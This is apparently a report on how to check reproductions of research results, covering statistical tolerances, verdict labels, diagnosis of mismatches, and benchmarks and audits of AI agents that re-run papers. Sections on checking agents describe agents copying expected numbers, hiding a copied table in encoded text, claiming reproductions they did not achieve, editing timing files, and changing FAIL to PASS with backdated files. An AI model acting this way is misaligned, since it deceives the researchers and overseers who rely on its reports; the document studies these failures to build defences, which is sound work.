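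|difference| + 1.645 × σ × √(1/n + 1/m) < margin.

In the example, the re-run differs from the reported score by 0.7 points, and the second term is 0.67. Their sum, 1.37, exceeds the 1-point margin, so the test does not show agreement. With three seeds on each side, the measured difference would have to be below 0.33 points to pass. A margin of 0.5 is impossible to meet because the second term alone is larger.

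To have an 80% chance of success when there is no real difference, the agent and the checker each need 5 runs of the method with a margin of 1 point, or 18 runs with a margin of 0.5 points. That is too many runs for routine checks, but it makes sense for results that someone will rely on heavily, such as a safety test that determines whether a company releases a model.

An equivalence test often fails only because the author and the checker both ran too few seeds, so a failure is not evidence against the author. The checker should report it as "agreement not shown" and give the measured difference.

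### False alarms and misses

A 95% tolerance rejects about one in 20 correctly reported results. If a checker tests 50 independent numbers this way, about 2.5 will fall outside the tolerance by chance, and the probability that at least one does is 92%. Two or three mismatches among 50 are therefore normal. Six or more would happen by chance less than 4% of the time, so they need an explanation.

Numbers from the same models are not independent. If the agent tested the same three models on ten test sets, one lucky seed could raise all ten scores together. The expected number of false alarms stays the same, but they come in clusters, so a group of related mismatches counts as roughly one mismatch.

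Widening the tolerance helps avoid false alarms but makes the check much weaker. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 50 numbers at about 5%, the checker would replace 1.96 with 3.29 in the formula, which would widen the tolerance for a three-run average from 0.80 to 1.34 points.

A wider tolerance causes more misses, which are wrong numbers that pass. Suppose the agent reported 81.4%, but its code averages 80.4%. With one new run and a tolerance of 1.13 points, the false number passes 60% of the time. With three new runs, it passes 24% of the time at a tolerance of 0.80 points and 88% of the time at 1.34. With ten new runs, the tolerance falls to 0.65 points and the false number passes about 1% of the time.

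Only more runs can reduce misses without causing more false alarms, but the checker does not need them for every number. The checker can use much less compute by keeping the 95% tolerance and re-running, with new seeds, only the experiments whose numbers fell outside it. A correctly reported number falls outside both times less than 1% of the time.

Some distortions are too small for any practical check on a single number to catch. If the agent trained ten seeds and reported the average of the best three, the score would be about 0.5 points too high on average, and it would usually pass a tolerance of 0.80. This kind of selection is easier to detect across a whole report. Without it, re-runs should come out below the reported numbers about half the time. If 35 of 50 independent numbers come out lower, the report is probably too favorable, even if every number is within its tolerance, because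 chance alone would produce at least that many in only about one in 300 reports.

When nobody has measured how much results normally vary between runs, the checker can't tell false alarms from real errors. Salunkhe and colleagues counted 76 runs in which an agent carried out the right experiment but missed the target. They had no human re-runs on the same computers, so they could not say how many of the misses were agents' mistakes and how many were ordinary variation.

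### Who should set the tolerance, and when

According to sysartifacts, reviewers at EuroSys 2021 had to reproduce a paper's main results "within the allowed tolerance" to award the Reproduced badge. The definition doesn't specify the tolerance or who sets it. Authors probably have a large say, because their appendix explains how to compare the output with the paper.

Authors know their experiments best, but they benefit from a wide tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 points, an agent could report almost any plausible score and pass. A checker who sets the tolerance after seeing the result can pick the verdict they want. The re-run at the start passes four of the seven rules in the table, so a checker could choose one of those four to call it a success, or insist on the printed digits to call it a failure. An AI agent rewarded for successful reproductions has an incentive to choose a rule that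 passes, and it can explain away almost any gap as "normal variation between runs".

Someone who does not gain from the outcome therefore has to set the tolerance before the re-run starts. Salunkhe and colleagues settled the target and the type of claim for each paper before any agent ran, and froze the grading rules three days later. The grader, a separate language model, may write that a tolerance seems too tight or too loose, but has to apply it anyway. It may correct a target only in narrow cases, such as when the paper contradicts that target, and has to record the change.

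Even when the tolerance is fixed, a checker can still adjust the experiment until the result falls inside it. The agents in that benchmark knew the number they were supposed to reach. Gao and Xiao added a second rule to prevent this. The agent that reviewed a mismatch could fix errors, but could not try other versions of the analysis to get closer to the published estimate. The equivalent for training runs is to choose the number of seeds in advance and report the results from all of them.

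Authors can make a result easier to check by publishing the score of every seed. "81.4 ± 0.5" is ambiguous, because authors use the sign for a standard deviation, a standard error or a 95% confidence interval. Depending on the meaning, the tolerance for a new three-run average would be 0.8, 1.4 or 0.7 points. With the individual scores, the checker can calculate the standard deviation directly, and the conference, journal or developer that ordered the check can prescribe the formula.

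An author could still exaggerate the spread to get a wider tolerance, but doing so weakens the paper's own claim. If the agent declared a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the tolerance for a three-run average would grow to 2.4 points. The reported gain of 1.2 points would then have a standard error of about 1.2, too large to distinguish the gain from zero. Reviewers should use the same σ to judge the claim and to set the tolerance, so that an author can't have both a wide tolerance and a convincing gain.

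## What to do when the numbers do not match

A re-run can land outside the tolerance because the reported result is wrong, the checker used the wrong settings file, a library changed, or the random seeds gave an unusual result. "Failed to reproduce" covers all of these, and readers can easily take it as an accusation. The checker therefore needs more precise verdicts and a routine for finding the cause.

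### Four verdicts

*Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that audits papers written by research agents and labels each re-run as matched, mismatched, blocked or not reproduced. The table gives workable definitions of these labels.

| Verdict | What happened | Evidence about the reported number |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | The experiment ran as described and the number fell within the tolerance | The released files produce it |
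| Mismatched | The experiment ran as described and the number fell outside the tolerance | The released files produce a different number |
| Blocked | A known obstacle, such as a missing file or too little GPU time, stopped the experiment | None |
| Not reproduced | The attempt gave no number fit for comparison, and nobody knows why | Almost none |

When Shen and colleagues score a paper, they count only "matched" as support for its claims and treat the other three labels alike. That is reasonable if the only question is whether the evidence supports a claim. They still keep the labels separate in the audit report, because a wrong number and a dead download link call for different responses.

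Other systems use a single middle category. *FactReview* (2026) has pass, fail and inconclusive, and in *From Prose to Properties* (2026) an inconclusive result neither supports nor weakens the claim. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) instead divides inconclusive results into incomplete audits and statistically uncertain results. This division is worth copying because running more seeds can settle statistical uncertainty but can't replace a missing file.

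A checker who gave up early can also use "blocked" as an excuse, so the label should come with proof of the obstacle, such as the error message or the faulty file.

### The weights file that was a web page

One agent-written report in Shen and colleagues' study gave a peak signal-to-noise ratio (a measure of how closely an image matches a reference, where higher is better) of 32.24, but the auditing system got 30.66. The system could run only the evaluation stage, because the stage that generates the results needed a file of trained weights, and that file contained a web page instead. A download script can cause this by saving an error page under the expected name.

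Shen and colleagues recorded the case as blocked rather than mismatched because the two numbers came from different computations. The reported 32.24 came from a full pipeline that optimized the result over seven seeds, while 30.66 came from the evaluation stage alone. The missing stage might have added the other 1.58, or the report might have been false. The re-run can't show which, so recording a mismatch would have implied that the agent exaggerated, without the experiment needed to show it. A static check found that the code agreed with the described method, but this doesn't show that the code reaches 32.24.

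The "blocked" verdict is provisional. If someone supplies the real weights, a checker can run the whole pipeline and report a proper result. Looking at the size and type of each downloaded file before the run takes seconds and would catch most faults of this kind.

### Finding the cause

Checkers should first look for mistakes in their own run. Salunkhe and colleagues classified 372 attempts by AI agents to reproduce machine learning results, of which 72 succeeded. The agent ran the right experiment and missed the target in only 76 of the 300 failures. In the others, it had gone wrong earlier, for example by running a different experiment (46) or measuring the wrong released file (38).

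*ReproRepo* (2026) has a separate category, "silent wrong number", for code that runs to the end but disagrees with the paper. Unlike a crash, this failure leaves no error message to start from, so the checker has to work through the possible causes, starting with the easiest to test and changing one thing at a time. Suppose three new seeds in the fine-tuning example average 79.0% instead of 81.4%. The 2.4-point gap is three times the tolerance of 0.80.

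The checker compares the command, code version and settings with those in the agent's log. If they match, the checker did not accidentally run a different experiment, such as training a smaller model that the script uses by default. The checker should also find out which file the reported number came from. Baek and Pradel found ten tables that none of the agents they tested could reproduce. For five of these tables, the results stored in the package differed from those the code produced when re-run, and the agents kept trying to reach the stored numbers until they ran out of steps. A checker in this position should stop and report both numbers.

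Matching file hashes and example counts rule out different inputs only if the checker also compares the data after preprocessing. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) surveyed seven papers on recognizing AI-generated images and found mismatches in four. In one case, discussion with the authors showed that the preprocessing differed from the paper's, and adding the missing operations made the numbers agree.

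Two results may not match because they use different metrics or units. Dong and colleagues give a constructed example in which a paper reports errors of 0.80 and 0.60 but the script prints 0.64 and 0.36. The paper gives the root mean squared error, and the script leaves out the square root. Dong and colleagues also mention a real case from the public challenge to reproduce ICML 2026 papers, in which the organizers withdrew a claim that a paper was wrong after finding that the re-run had compared running times in different units. A ratio of exactly 60, 100 or 1,000 between two numbers strongly suggests a unit mismatch.

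In the fine-tuning example, the checker can run the test script on the agent's saved answers. If it gives 81.4%, the scoring is the same and the difference comes from an earlier step. Testing the agent's three saved models then takes half a GPU-hour, or $1. If they also score 81.4%, the difference comes from the training.

**Same software.** Installing the exact versions used in the original experiment rules out changes in libraries and other programs. Without this step, a version difference can be mistaken for randomness. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes a re-run of another team's analysis in which four of six tables matched byte for byte. The other two contained confidence intervals from a bootstrap, which resamples the data at random. The checkers assumed, without testing, that the bootstrap had no seed, and relaxed their rule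 that every table must match exactly. The bootstrap did have a seed, and the difference disappeared on a supported version of the interpreter, the program that runs the code. The mistake did little harm, since all 330 intervals overlapped with the originals.

Running more seeds helps show whether chance explains the gap. This check comes late because it uses GPU time and cannot correct a wrong dataset. If the standard deviation between runs really is 0.5 points, the gap of 2.4 points is almost six standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. For a gap of 1 point, three more runs at $24 would be well worth the money.

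Asking the author can help, because the author may know about a step that nobody wrote down. Hardwicke, Bohn and colleagues (2021), in *Analytic reproducibility in articles receiving open data badges*, checked 789 numbers from 25 psychology articles with shared data and counted any difference of 10% or more as major. They reproduced nine articles on their own and six more with the authors' help, once because an author pointed out a footnote they had missed. Seven articles still had problems after the authors helped, and in three cases the authors gave no substantive reply. Most of the articles had no analysis scripts, so the checkers were closer to reimplementing the analyses than re-running them, and unclear descriptions of the analysis were the main cause of problems.

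Hardwicke and colleagues never found the cause of many of the mismatches. The 37 major differences that remained did not appear to affect any article's conclusions. *Data availability, reusability, and analytic reproducibility*, a study of 35 articles in the journal *Cognition*, had similar results. The checkers reproduced 31% of the articles on their own and another 31% with the authors' help.

A question to the author should include the command, the output and a list of the causes already ruled out. The checker should then test the author's answer with another run. This test matters even more when the author is an AI agent, which can produce a plausible explanation for almost any gap. If the gap remains after every step, the verdict is "mismatched, cause unknown".

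*AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) has a language model sort failed re-analyses of US cancer registry data by cause. One label covers missing data, another covers papers that describe their analysis too vaguely, and most of the others cover the checker's own errors, such as selecting the wrong patients or dividing by the wrong total. A checker who kept a record like this could see whether their mismatches come mostly from the papers or from their own errors.

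Results that match need some diagnosis too, because a checker who examines only mismatches will miss mistakes that happen to produce agreement. The first three steps take almost no effort, so the checker can apply them to a random sample of matched results.

### The STAI-X audit

Dong and colleagues audited the 36 STAI-X 2026 papers, which had 133 tables and figures in their main texts, and distinguished failed re-runs from faults in the papers.

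Authors first completed a checklist with a row for each table or figure, giving the script and command that produce it, the expected output and running time, and any tolerance. They also stated whether the data were available and whether their files could reproduce the item fully, partly or not at all. An AI agent then checked each item, with a 30-minute limit. A second agent reviewed its findings, and human reviewers approved every request before it went to the authors.

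The agents recorded whether the code produced new output, what problems they found, and whether the output agreed with the paper. Human reviewers compared the figures. The agents judged separately whether the authors had to clarify or repair anything. One package could run only a demonstration for a single city, but the authors had declared this, so they received no request. Another experiment would have taken five hours, far beyond the limit. Its authors received a request because the core code was missing, so more time would not have helped.

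| Did the code produce new output? | Authors had to act | No request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3 | 45 | 48 |
| No | 17 | 68 | 85 |

If the conference had sent a request after every failed execution, it would have sent 68 that the agents considered unjustified. It would also have missed three items whose code ran but gave wrong or incomplete output. Time and resource limits prevented full reproduction of about half the items, so the audit gives little evidence of how many of the 133 results are reproducible.

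The 20 requests went to ten papers. Fourteen concerned missing code, nine of them in a single paper. All ten teams updated their code, and two also revised their papers. The conference eventually closed every request:

- Nine after the agent ran the code successfully.
- Six after the agent confirmed that the authors had supplied the missing code, without a full reproduction.
- Three after further explanation from the authors and checks by reviewers.
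- Two after human reviewers overruled the agent. In one of these, the supposedly missing calculation was elsewhere in the package.

A closed request therefore means that the authors dealt with the problem to the reviewers' satisfaction, which is weaker than a matched result.

### How a checklist can hide a fault

To see how much the authors' statements mattered, Dong and colleagues repeated the audit on the ten papers that had received requests. They ran it three times with the completed checklists and three times with blank ones, for 117 assessments of each kind. The agents asked for action in 58.1% of assessments with completed checklists and 71.8% with blank ones. Both rates are high because these papers were already known to have problems.

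Some of the drop in requests is probably an improvement, since a declared limit on the data is no reason to contact the authors. A completed checklist could also lead to more requests, for example when the authors had promised a script that was missing. But the comparison had no independent list of real faults, so some of the requests that were never sent may have been justified.

The authors' checklist for one table included instructions to assemble it from saved results. All three agents with that checklist did so and checked nothing else. One agent with a blank checklist traced the numbers back to the datasets and read the code that had generated them. The saved data did reproduce the table, but the code used a different threshold from the one in the paper. The other agents missed this because they followed the authors' instructions.

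Declarations can also make a checker too lenient. Dong and colleagues cite a test of an AI assistant that evaluates authors' checklists at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. When researchers rewrote the checklist explanations without changing the papers, the assistant's evaluations became more favorable. A research agent that writes its own declarations could learn to exploit this. For the most important results, a conference could audit once with the checklist and once without it, and have a person review the differences. This doubles the auditing work and could still miss problems, since only some of the agents with blank checklists looked beyond the saved data.

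### Who has to prove what

A failed re-run is weak evidence against an honest author. Miske and colleagues list several innocent explanations: the data or software differed from the original, the checker made a mistake or gave up too early, or the paper described the analysis incompletely. Let f be the share of reported results that are false, a the probability that a re-run of a false result fails, and b the probability that a re-run of a true one fails. The probability that a result is false, given a failed re-run, is

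f × a / (f × a + (1 − f) × b).

Suppose a tenth of results are false, and re-runs fail for 80% of false results and 40% of true ones. A failed re-run then raises the probability that a result is false only from 10% to 18%. Diagnosis removes many of the innocent failures. If it reduces the failure rate for true results from 40% to 5%, the probability becomes 64%. These inputs are invented, but they show why an accusation should wait for the diagnosis. Even after diagnosis, checkers can disagree. In *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, Abid counts 242 papers on which independent teams got conflicting results.

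Being unable to check a result is not evidence that it is wrong. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* reports that 105 of the 143 papers tested (73.5%) were at least approximately reproducible. Those 105 were only 17.5% of the full sample of 600 papers, most of which had no available data. The 73.5% figure is the better guide to how often papers report their numbers accurately, while the 17.5% figure better indicates how many papers a reader can currently verify.

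Some developers give research agents no credit for results that cannot be verified. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, tests whether agents can reimplement machine learning papers. Each agent must submit a script that reproduces its results, which the graders run on a fresh machine. Without a script, the agent scores zero on every item that depends on running code, though it can still earn credit for the code it wrote. *AutoResearch* (2026) similarly accepts negative results supported by evidence and rejects positive results that are not.

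The main argument for this rule is that if a blocked result kept its reward, an agent with a false number could avoid being caught by supplying a broken weights file. Supplying a runnable experiment is also easier for an agent than for a person, because an agent can work in a container from the start and save every command, whereas a researcher may have to reconstruct an analysis from years ago. A wrongly rejected agent can submit again, without the damage that a false accusation can do to a person's career. Finally, Hardwicke and colleagues spent a median of seven hours checking each article, which would be impractical for thousands of agent reports.

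One argument against the rule is that honest agents would lose credit for obstacles they did not cause, such as a provider retiring a commercial model. Expensive experiments are the hardest to re-run, so training with this rule could teach agents to avoid them. Checkers are also inconsistent. In Dong and colleagues' three repeats with completed checklists, the checking agents asked for action on 22, 25 and 21 of the same 39 items. The rule would also reject a lot of current work, since most of the systems Ding and colleagues surveyed released neither seeds nor execution traces.

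These objections are good reasons to let agents repair their packages and to give them the checker's machine specifications and time limit in advance. They are weaker reasons to give credit without evidence. Journals such as the *American Journal of Political Science* already withhold publication from human authors until someone has reproduced their numbers, without accusing anyone of misconduct. So agents and people differ less than it first appears. Authors have to supply evidence before they receive credit, as critics do before they call a published result false.

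Denying credit for a claim should be separate from penalizing it. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes a case in which nothing linked an agent's saved runs to the version of the code that produced them. The reviewers labeled the claim unverifiable and noted that the missing link did not prove the wrong code had run. A developer training an agent could give such a claim no reward and penalize only mismatches that remain after diagnosis.

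The same applies to agents that do the checking. Salunkhe and colleagues give an agent no credit for reporting that a file was unavailable, because they had already removed papers with missing files. But if the grader judges the report credible, it records that judgment so that a person can recheck the paper.

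## Giving the re-running to AI agents

AI agents can install old software, run an author's scripts and compare the numbers, and they cost much less than a person when a paper is easy to re-run. They are very good at re-running code that people have already got working, but much worse with papers that nobody has tried to re-run before. They also sometimes report a match without having run the experiment, so someone has to check their work.

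### Benchmarks made from code that works

CORE-Bench (Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tests AI agents on re-running published code. The best agent of that year got 19% of the tasks right on the hardest level, according to *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026). It combined OpenAI's GPT-4o with CORE-Agent, a program that carries out the model's commands and returns the output. In later tests with CORE-Agent, GPT-4.1 scored 33.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51.1%.

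In 2026 the benchmark stopped separating the leading agents. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reviewed agents' logs on the 45 hardest tasks and 27 new candidates to find tasks that did not measure what they should, then built a corrected version of the benchmark. The best agent, CORE-Agent with Claude Opus 4.6, scored 100%. The next four tied at 97.4%, probably a difference of one task.

Scores depend heavily on the program that runs the model. When both ran GPT-5.4, OpenAI's coding agent Codex scored about 44 points higher than CORE-Agent. A low score may therefore come from the program rather than the model.

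Results from the social sciences are similar. Alizadeh and colleagues collected 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the tasks right, while Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1%. Claude Code got every task right for 78.0% of the papers, and Codex did so for 35.8%. Codex gave no answer for 17.8% of the tasks, often because an R package was missing or a file path existed only on the author's computer. Claude Code fixed all such faults on its own.

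Memory of the published papers probably explains little of this success. The team had removed names and titles from the files, and when asked to identify the papers, Claude Code got the title, authors, journal and year all correct for only 11.1% of them. It also did about as well on papers published after its training data ended (96.2%) as on earlier ones (93.3%).

Both benchmarks, however, consist almost entirely of results that people had already reproduced. For the social science tasks, the team kept only results that came out identical in three manual runs, plus ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing. The scores therefore measure how well an agent runs code that is known to work, which someone checking a new paper doesn't know in advance.

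### A hundred papers that nobody had re-run first

RECLAIM, the benchmark that Salunkhe and colleagues published in September 2026, comes closer to that situation. Its 100 papers appeared at NeurIPS 2025. The team confirmed that each paper's released files were accessible, but did not reproduce the results beforehand. It divided the papers into three levels by what their authors had released.

| Level | Released by the authors | The agent's job | Share of conference papers | Best agent's success rate |
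|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Code, data and trained weights | Run or evaluate what is there | 33% | 41% (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) |
| Retrain | Code and data | Train the model, then test it | 44% | 27% (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) |
| Reimplement | No code, but the data are public | Write the code from the paper | 13% | 15% (Muse Spark 1.2) |

The shares come from an automated survey of 687 papers. The remaining 10% had blocked files or no experiments. The lowest level is what this report calls reimplementation, so the first two levels are a better guide to re-running.

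Each agent received the paper, links to the released files and one number to reproduce, but not the settings that produce it. It could install software, write code and book GPU time up to a limit set for that paper. At the end it reported what it had run, what it had measured and whether it considered the result reproduced.

A different model, Claude Sonnet 5, then graded the attempt from the logs and output files. It was instructed to treat the agent's report as unverified claims and to trace every number to the run that produced it. When the logs weren't enough to settle a question, it recomputed scores from the saved outputs, but it never reran the experiment. If the agent had copied any number from the paper, the grade was zero. Three people also graded the attempts without seeing the model's grades. The model's verdicts agreed with theirs with an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 would mean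 no false alarms and no misses.

The four agents reproduced 73 results in 400 attempts. Weighting the best agent's success rates by the shares in the table gives an overall rate of about 30% for papers at that conference that have experiments and accessible files. This estimate is rough because the benchmark excludes experiments that need more than 96 GPU-hours or a paid model service. With about 33 papers at each level and one attempt per agent on each paper, only the best agent's drop in success rate from Run to Reimplement is clearly larger than chance would produce.

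The most surprising failures were on papers that had released everything. DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed to reproduce 20 of these 34. Most agents stopped early rather than running out of computing time. Unsuccessful attempts used an average of 29% of their GPU allowance. On the papers with the largest allowances, the agents used 6.2% of the available time and reproduced one result in 48 attempts.

The most common mistake, made in 63 attempts, was to implement the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In 58 of the 73 successful attempts (79%), the agent ran the authors' main script, compared with 160 of the 299 failed attempts whose cause the team classified (54%). When a successful agent had to rebuild a component, it checked that component against a figure in the paper before using GPU time on the full experiment. Short trial runs made less difference, appearing in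 62% of successes and 49% of failures. It is probably worth telling a checking agent to start with the authors' command and to confirm one intermediate number before any long run.

The agents' own claims of success were unreliable. They claimed 128 reproductions, but the grader confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43, and the grader confirmed 10 of its attempts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed only 19, although 27 of its attempts had succeeded.

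The fourth model in the test was Qwen3.6-27B. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost. The best of those models are stronger than any of the four tested, so 41% understates what agents could do at the end of 2026, though it is hard to tell by how much. In the study by Wang, Meng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 used the original code to reproduce 89% of the results it attempted, but people had already reproduced all of those results. The gap between 41% and 89% comes partly from the stronger model and partly from the easier papers. RECLAIM has no human re-runs, so some of its 100 results may be impossible for anyone to reproduce.

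### How a checking agent can cheat

A checker who wants a match can copy the expected number in seconds from the paper, and often from a results file released with the code. Baek and Pradel examined 30 scripts in which agents had copied a table they were supposed to reproduce. In 12, the agent copied a stored results file. In seven, it copied output saved in a notebook, and in another seven it converted the paper from PDF to text and extracted the table. In three, it worked out the numbers from the surrounding prose, and in one it searched for the preprint online and downloaded it.

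Some agents disguised the copying. During the system's development, one agent noted that its instructions forbade putting the table's text in the script. It instead encoded the table as a string of unreadable characters, which a search for the expected numbers would have missed, and had the script decode them at the end.

Cleaning the folder and cutting off the network, as for any re-run, would have stopped 20 of the 30. The other ten relied on the paper itself. Alizadeh and colleagues tested the effect of withholding the paper. On the ten impossible tasks, the right answer was that the result could not be reproduced from the files supplied. Without the paper, both agents gave that answer every time. With it, over three runs of the ten tasks, accuracy fell to 63.3% for Claude Code (11 wrong answers) and 90.0% for Codex (3 wrong answers), because the agents tended to return the published number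 instead. Ten tasks are few, but the error is serious because it records a blocked re-run as a match.

Giving the agents the paper also raised overall accuracy, from 93.4% to 94.5% for Claude Code and from 62.1% to 65.4% for Codex, and Codex failed outright on far fewer papers. A sensible compromise would be to give the agent the methods section and the table layouts but withhold the results.

In the same study, prompts that put agreement with the paper ahead of faithfully running the supplied code led agents to search for an analysis that gave the reported result. It is therefore safer to ask an agent to "run this and report what comes out" than to "confirm that this gives 81.4%".

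### Artisan's defences, step by step

Baek and Pradel built Artisan around the problem of copying. Suppose it had to reproduce the table of scores in the fine-tuning example.

Artisan first replaces the digits of the results with question marks. The agent sees the rows for the new method and the baseline, with a score of "??.?%" in each. This gives it the quantities to compute and the layout to use, but not the expected values.

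The agent then has to write a script that regenerates the table from the released files. The script may call the authors' code, or repair it where it is broken. It must run without any agent, so a reader who doubts the verdict can read the script and rerun it. With most other systems, the reader gets a verdict or a list of numbers and has to either trust it or read a long record of the agent's actions.

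When the agent submits the script, an ordinary program runs it in a fresh container and compares the output with the real table. If the script crashes, the agent gets the error message. If some numbers are wrong, the agent learns which ones were right but doesn't see the correct values for the rest. For example, if a script produced 80.2% for the baseline and 79.0% for the new method, and only the baseline was right, the agent would get back a table with the baseline filled in and question marks for the new method.

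If a script prints the right table, a second judge, a language model, reads the script to check how it got its numbers. The judge accepts full and last-mile re-runs but rejects scripts that only copy the numbers. After a rejection, the agent must look for another way, and it can keep trying until it has used 30 steps or a dollar of model time.

With GPT-5.1, Artisan reproduced 44 of 60 tables, 24 by a full re-run and 20 by a last-mile re-run. Of the other 16 scripts, ten produced wrong numbers, four crashed and two copied the results. The simpler agent that Artisan is based on reproduced 14 tables with the same model.

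Baek and Pradel also switched off the two judges one at a time. Without the judge of the method, copied tables rose from 2 to 21 and successes fell to 27. Without the program that runs the script and compares the output, successes also fell to 27, mostly because more scripts crashed or gave wrong numbers. A system that checked only whether the numbers matched would have counted those 21 copied tables as reproductions.

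In a test on 90 scripts, the method's judge caught 27 of 30 copies and wrongly flagged 2 of 60 honest scripts as copies. It was worse at judging depth, labeling 11 of 30 last-mile scripts as full re-runs. It can't run anything, so it has to guess whether a file that a script prints was there from the start or an earlier line created it. A person should therefore confirm the depth before reporting it.

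A drawback of the feedback is that an agent that learns which numbers are right can try one analysis after another until the judge accepts them all. In one case, the output judge rejected a table of p-values. The agent examined the released files further, realized that the published values included a correction for multiple testing that the released code applied too late, and added the correction. That was a legitimate repair because the paper reported corrected values. But the judge would also have accepted an arbitrary change that happened to give the right digits. The change is at least visible in the script, so a reader can object to it.

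Artisan handles only tables and requires the output to match exactly, so it could recount the saved answers in the fine-tuning example but could not judge a fresh training run. Its developers note that it could not reproduce their own paper, because its language model gives different output each time. Extending it to training would require adding a tolerance to the output judge, which would give the agent more room to reach an acceptable number by trial and error.

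### Twenty errors in papers with badges

Artisan's scripts also exposed mistakes in the papers. When a script seemed sound but its output differed from the published table, Baek and Pradel looked for the reason. They found 20 previously unreported errors in 13 of the 23 papers. All 13 had earned the Reusable badge.

In nine of the 20 cases, the released code or data differed from the version used to produce the published numbers. Five were transcription errors, such as a 1.15 in a paper where the files gave 0.15. Four were rounding errors, and two were faults in the released files themselves. One table had 29 wrong entries. Baek and Pradel reported the 16 cases that went beyond rounding, and the papers' authors confirmed 14.

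When Artisan's results disagreed with a paper's, a person still had to decide whether the script, the paper or the released files were wrong, which takes much longer than running the script. But errors in 13 of 23 papers is a high rate for work that had already passed a conference's evaluation, and showing where the results disagree saves most of the search.

### Matching numbers that auditors threw out

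In *ReproBridge* (November 2026), Wang, Meng and colleagues measured how often an agent's result matched the published one without being a real reproduction. The agents could see the published scores. A separate auditing agent then traced every result within the tolerance back through the output file, the log and the script that produced it.

The auditor could reject a match only if the agent had copied the value, replaced the measurement with a different one, altered a number that went into the formula, chosen which result to report after seeing the values, or computed the wrong statistic. Suspicion alone was not enough. One session looked for violations and a second tried to refute each of them. If the evidence was still in dispute, a panel examined it.

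Across the four models that worked from the original code, 3,473 results matched in the first round, and the auditor rejected 330 of them, or 9.5%. The rejection rate ranged from 4.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 19.9% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Without the audit, Gemini's success rate would have been 84% instead of 68%.

In one rejected case, the agent was timing one pass through the training data. It measured about 32.5, 53 and 92 seconds for three models but reported 206, 335 and 579 seconds, which it had projected from timings on part of the data. It edited the result files between 8 and 17 minutes after the programs had finished. The measured times would also have passed, since both sets were within the tolerance. In another case the scores were real, but the agent had changed a "FAIL" to "PASS" in its own records and backdated the files. Comparing the reported numbers with the paper's can't catch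 either problem. The altered times were found by comparing the agent's files with the system's separate record of the output.

The agents took far fewer shortcuts when Wang, Meng and colleagues gave them a repaired version of each package, with working software, scripts that launch each experiment and a guide. The auditor rejected 39 of 3,859 matches, about 1%, and the average success rate of the four models rose from 76.4% to 92.6%. Many of the invalid matches with the original packages therefore seem to have come from agents that got stuck and improvised.

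The auditor's judgments also need checking. Two people reviewed 818 outcomes from eight papers and found 39 invalid ones. The auditor had missed 8 of these, about a fifth, and had wrongly rejected 4 of the 779 valid outcomes.

### Agents and badge decisions

Deciding on a badge requires broader judgment than checking whether a number matches. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation*, built an agent called ArtifactCopilot that reviews an artifact in fixed stages and recommends one of four outcomes: no badge, Available, Functional or Reusable. It follows a scoring guide that the team based on the ACM's policy, interviews with 20 people who had experience with artifacts, and trial reviews.

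Under this guide, only output generated by the reviewer, not stored results, counts as evidence that an artifact works. The agent also grades its own repairs. Installing a missing package is harmless, but changing the algorithm or the metric rules out the Functional badge.

On 60 artifacts from software engineering conferences, ArtifactCopilot agreed with human reviewers on the exact outcome 70.56% of the time. Two of the researchers reviewed every artifact again, because artifacts that earned a badge years ago may no longer work, and a third settled their disagreements. The figure therefore measures agreement with reviewers who applied their own scoring guide, and doesn't show how often the agent would have reached the same decision as a conference's committee.

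ArtifactCopilot's errors were mostly too cautious. When it recommended at least a Functional badge, the humans agreed in 98.55% of cases, but it found only 70.59% of the artifacts they considered functional and about half of those they considered reusable. Most disagreements were about whether an output supported a claim in the paper, or whether a second use of the code was different enough to count as reuse. ArtifactCopilot gave the same outcome in all three runs for only 32 of the 60 artifacts.

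The scoring guide helped other agents too. Three general coding agents that had only the ACM's badge definitions agreed with the humans on 34% to 49% of the artifacts. Adding the guide raised this to between 53% and 56%, and adding instructions for each stage raised it to between 59% and 68%. People also struggled, and two of the researchers who used a draft of the guide on 24 artifacts agreed on only 54.2% of the badges. This supports the EuroSys organisers' complaint that the ACM's definitions leave reviewers to work out the criteria for themselves.

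Wu and colleagues recommend the agent as an assistant that collects evidence for a human reviewer. In a small trial, eight researchers did 16 reviews using the agent's report and reached the same decision as the report in 15. That could mean that the reports were good or that the reviewers deferred to them, and the trial could not distinguish between the two. A committee that uses such reports could have some reviewers decide before reading them. ArtifactCopilot does not award the Results Reproduced badge, so the agent is more useful for screening artifacts than for confirming numbers.

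### The ICML 2026 reproduction challenge

The largest trial of agents as checkers was ICML 2026 Agent Repro, a public event held from July 15 to August 2, 2026. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and AlphaXiv, a website about research papers, invited people to use their own coding agents to reproduce the main claims of every paper at ICML 2026. They asked each participant to pick a paper, give it to an agent and publish a logbook of the experiments, simplifications, failures and results.

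Under the organisers' ICML 2026 Agent Repro guide, an agent had to create the logbook before doing anything else, identify the paper's claims, and log its work as it went, with a separate page for each claim. An automated judge then read the logbook, and any verified claims appeared on a public leaderboard. The organisers welcomed several attempts on the same paper.

Salunkhe and colleagues report that the judge had instructions to distrust each agent's assessment of its own work, and that the organisers rechecked every claim that a paper was wrong. The organisers withdrew one of these claims, which turned out to result from the unit error described earlier.

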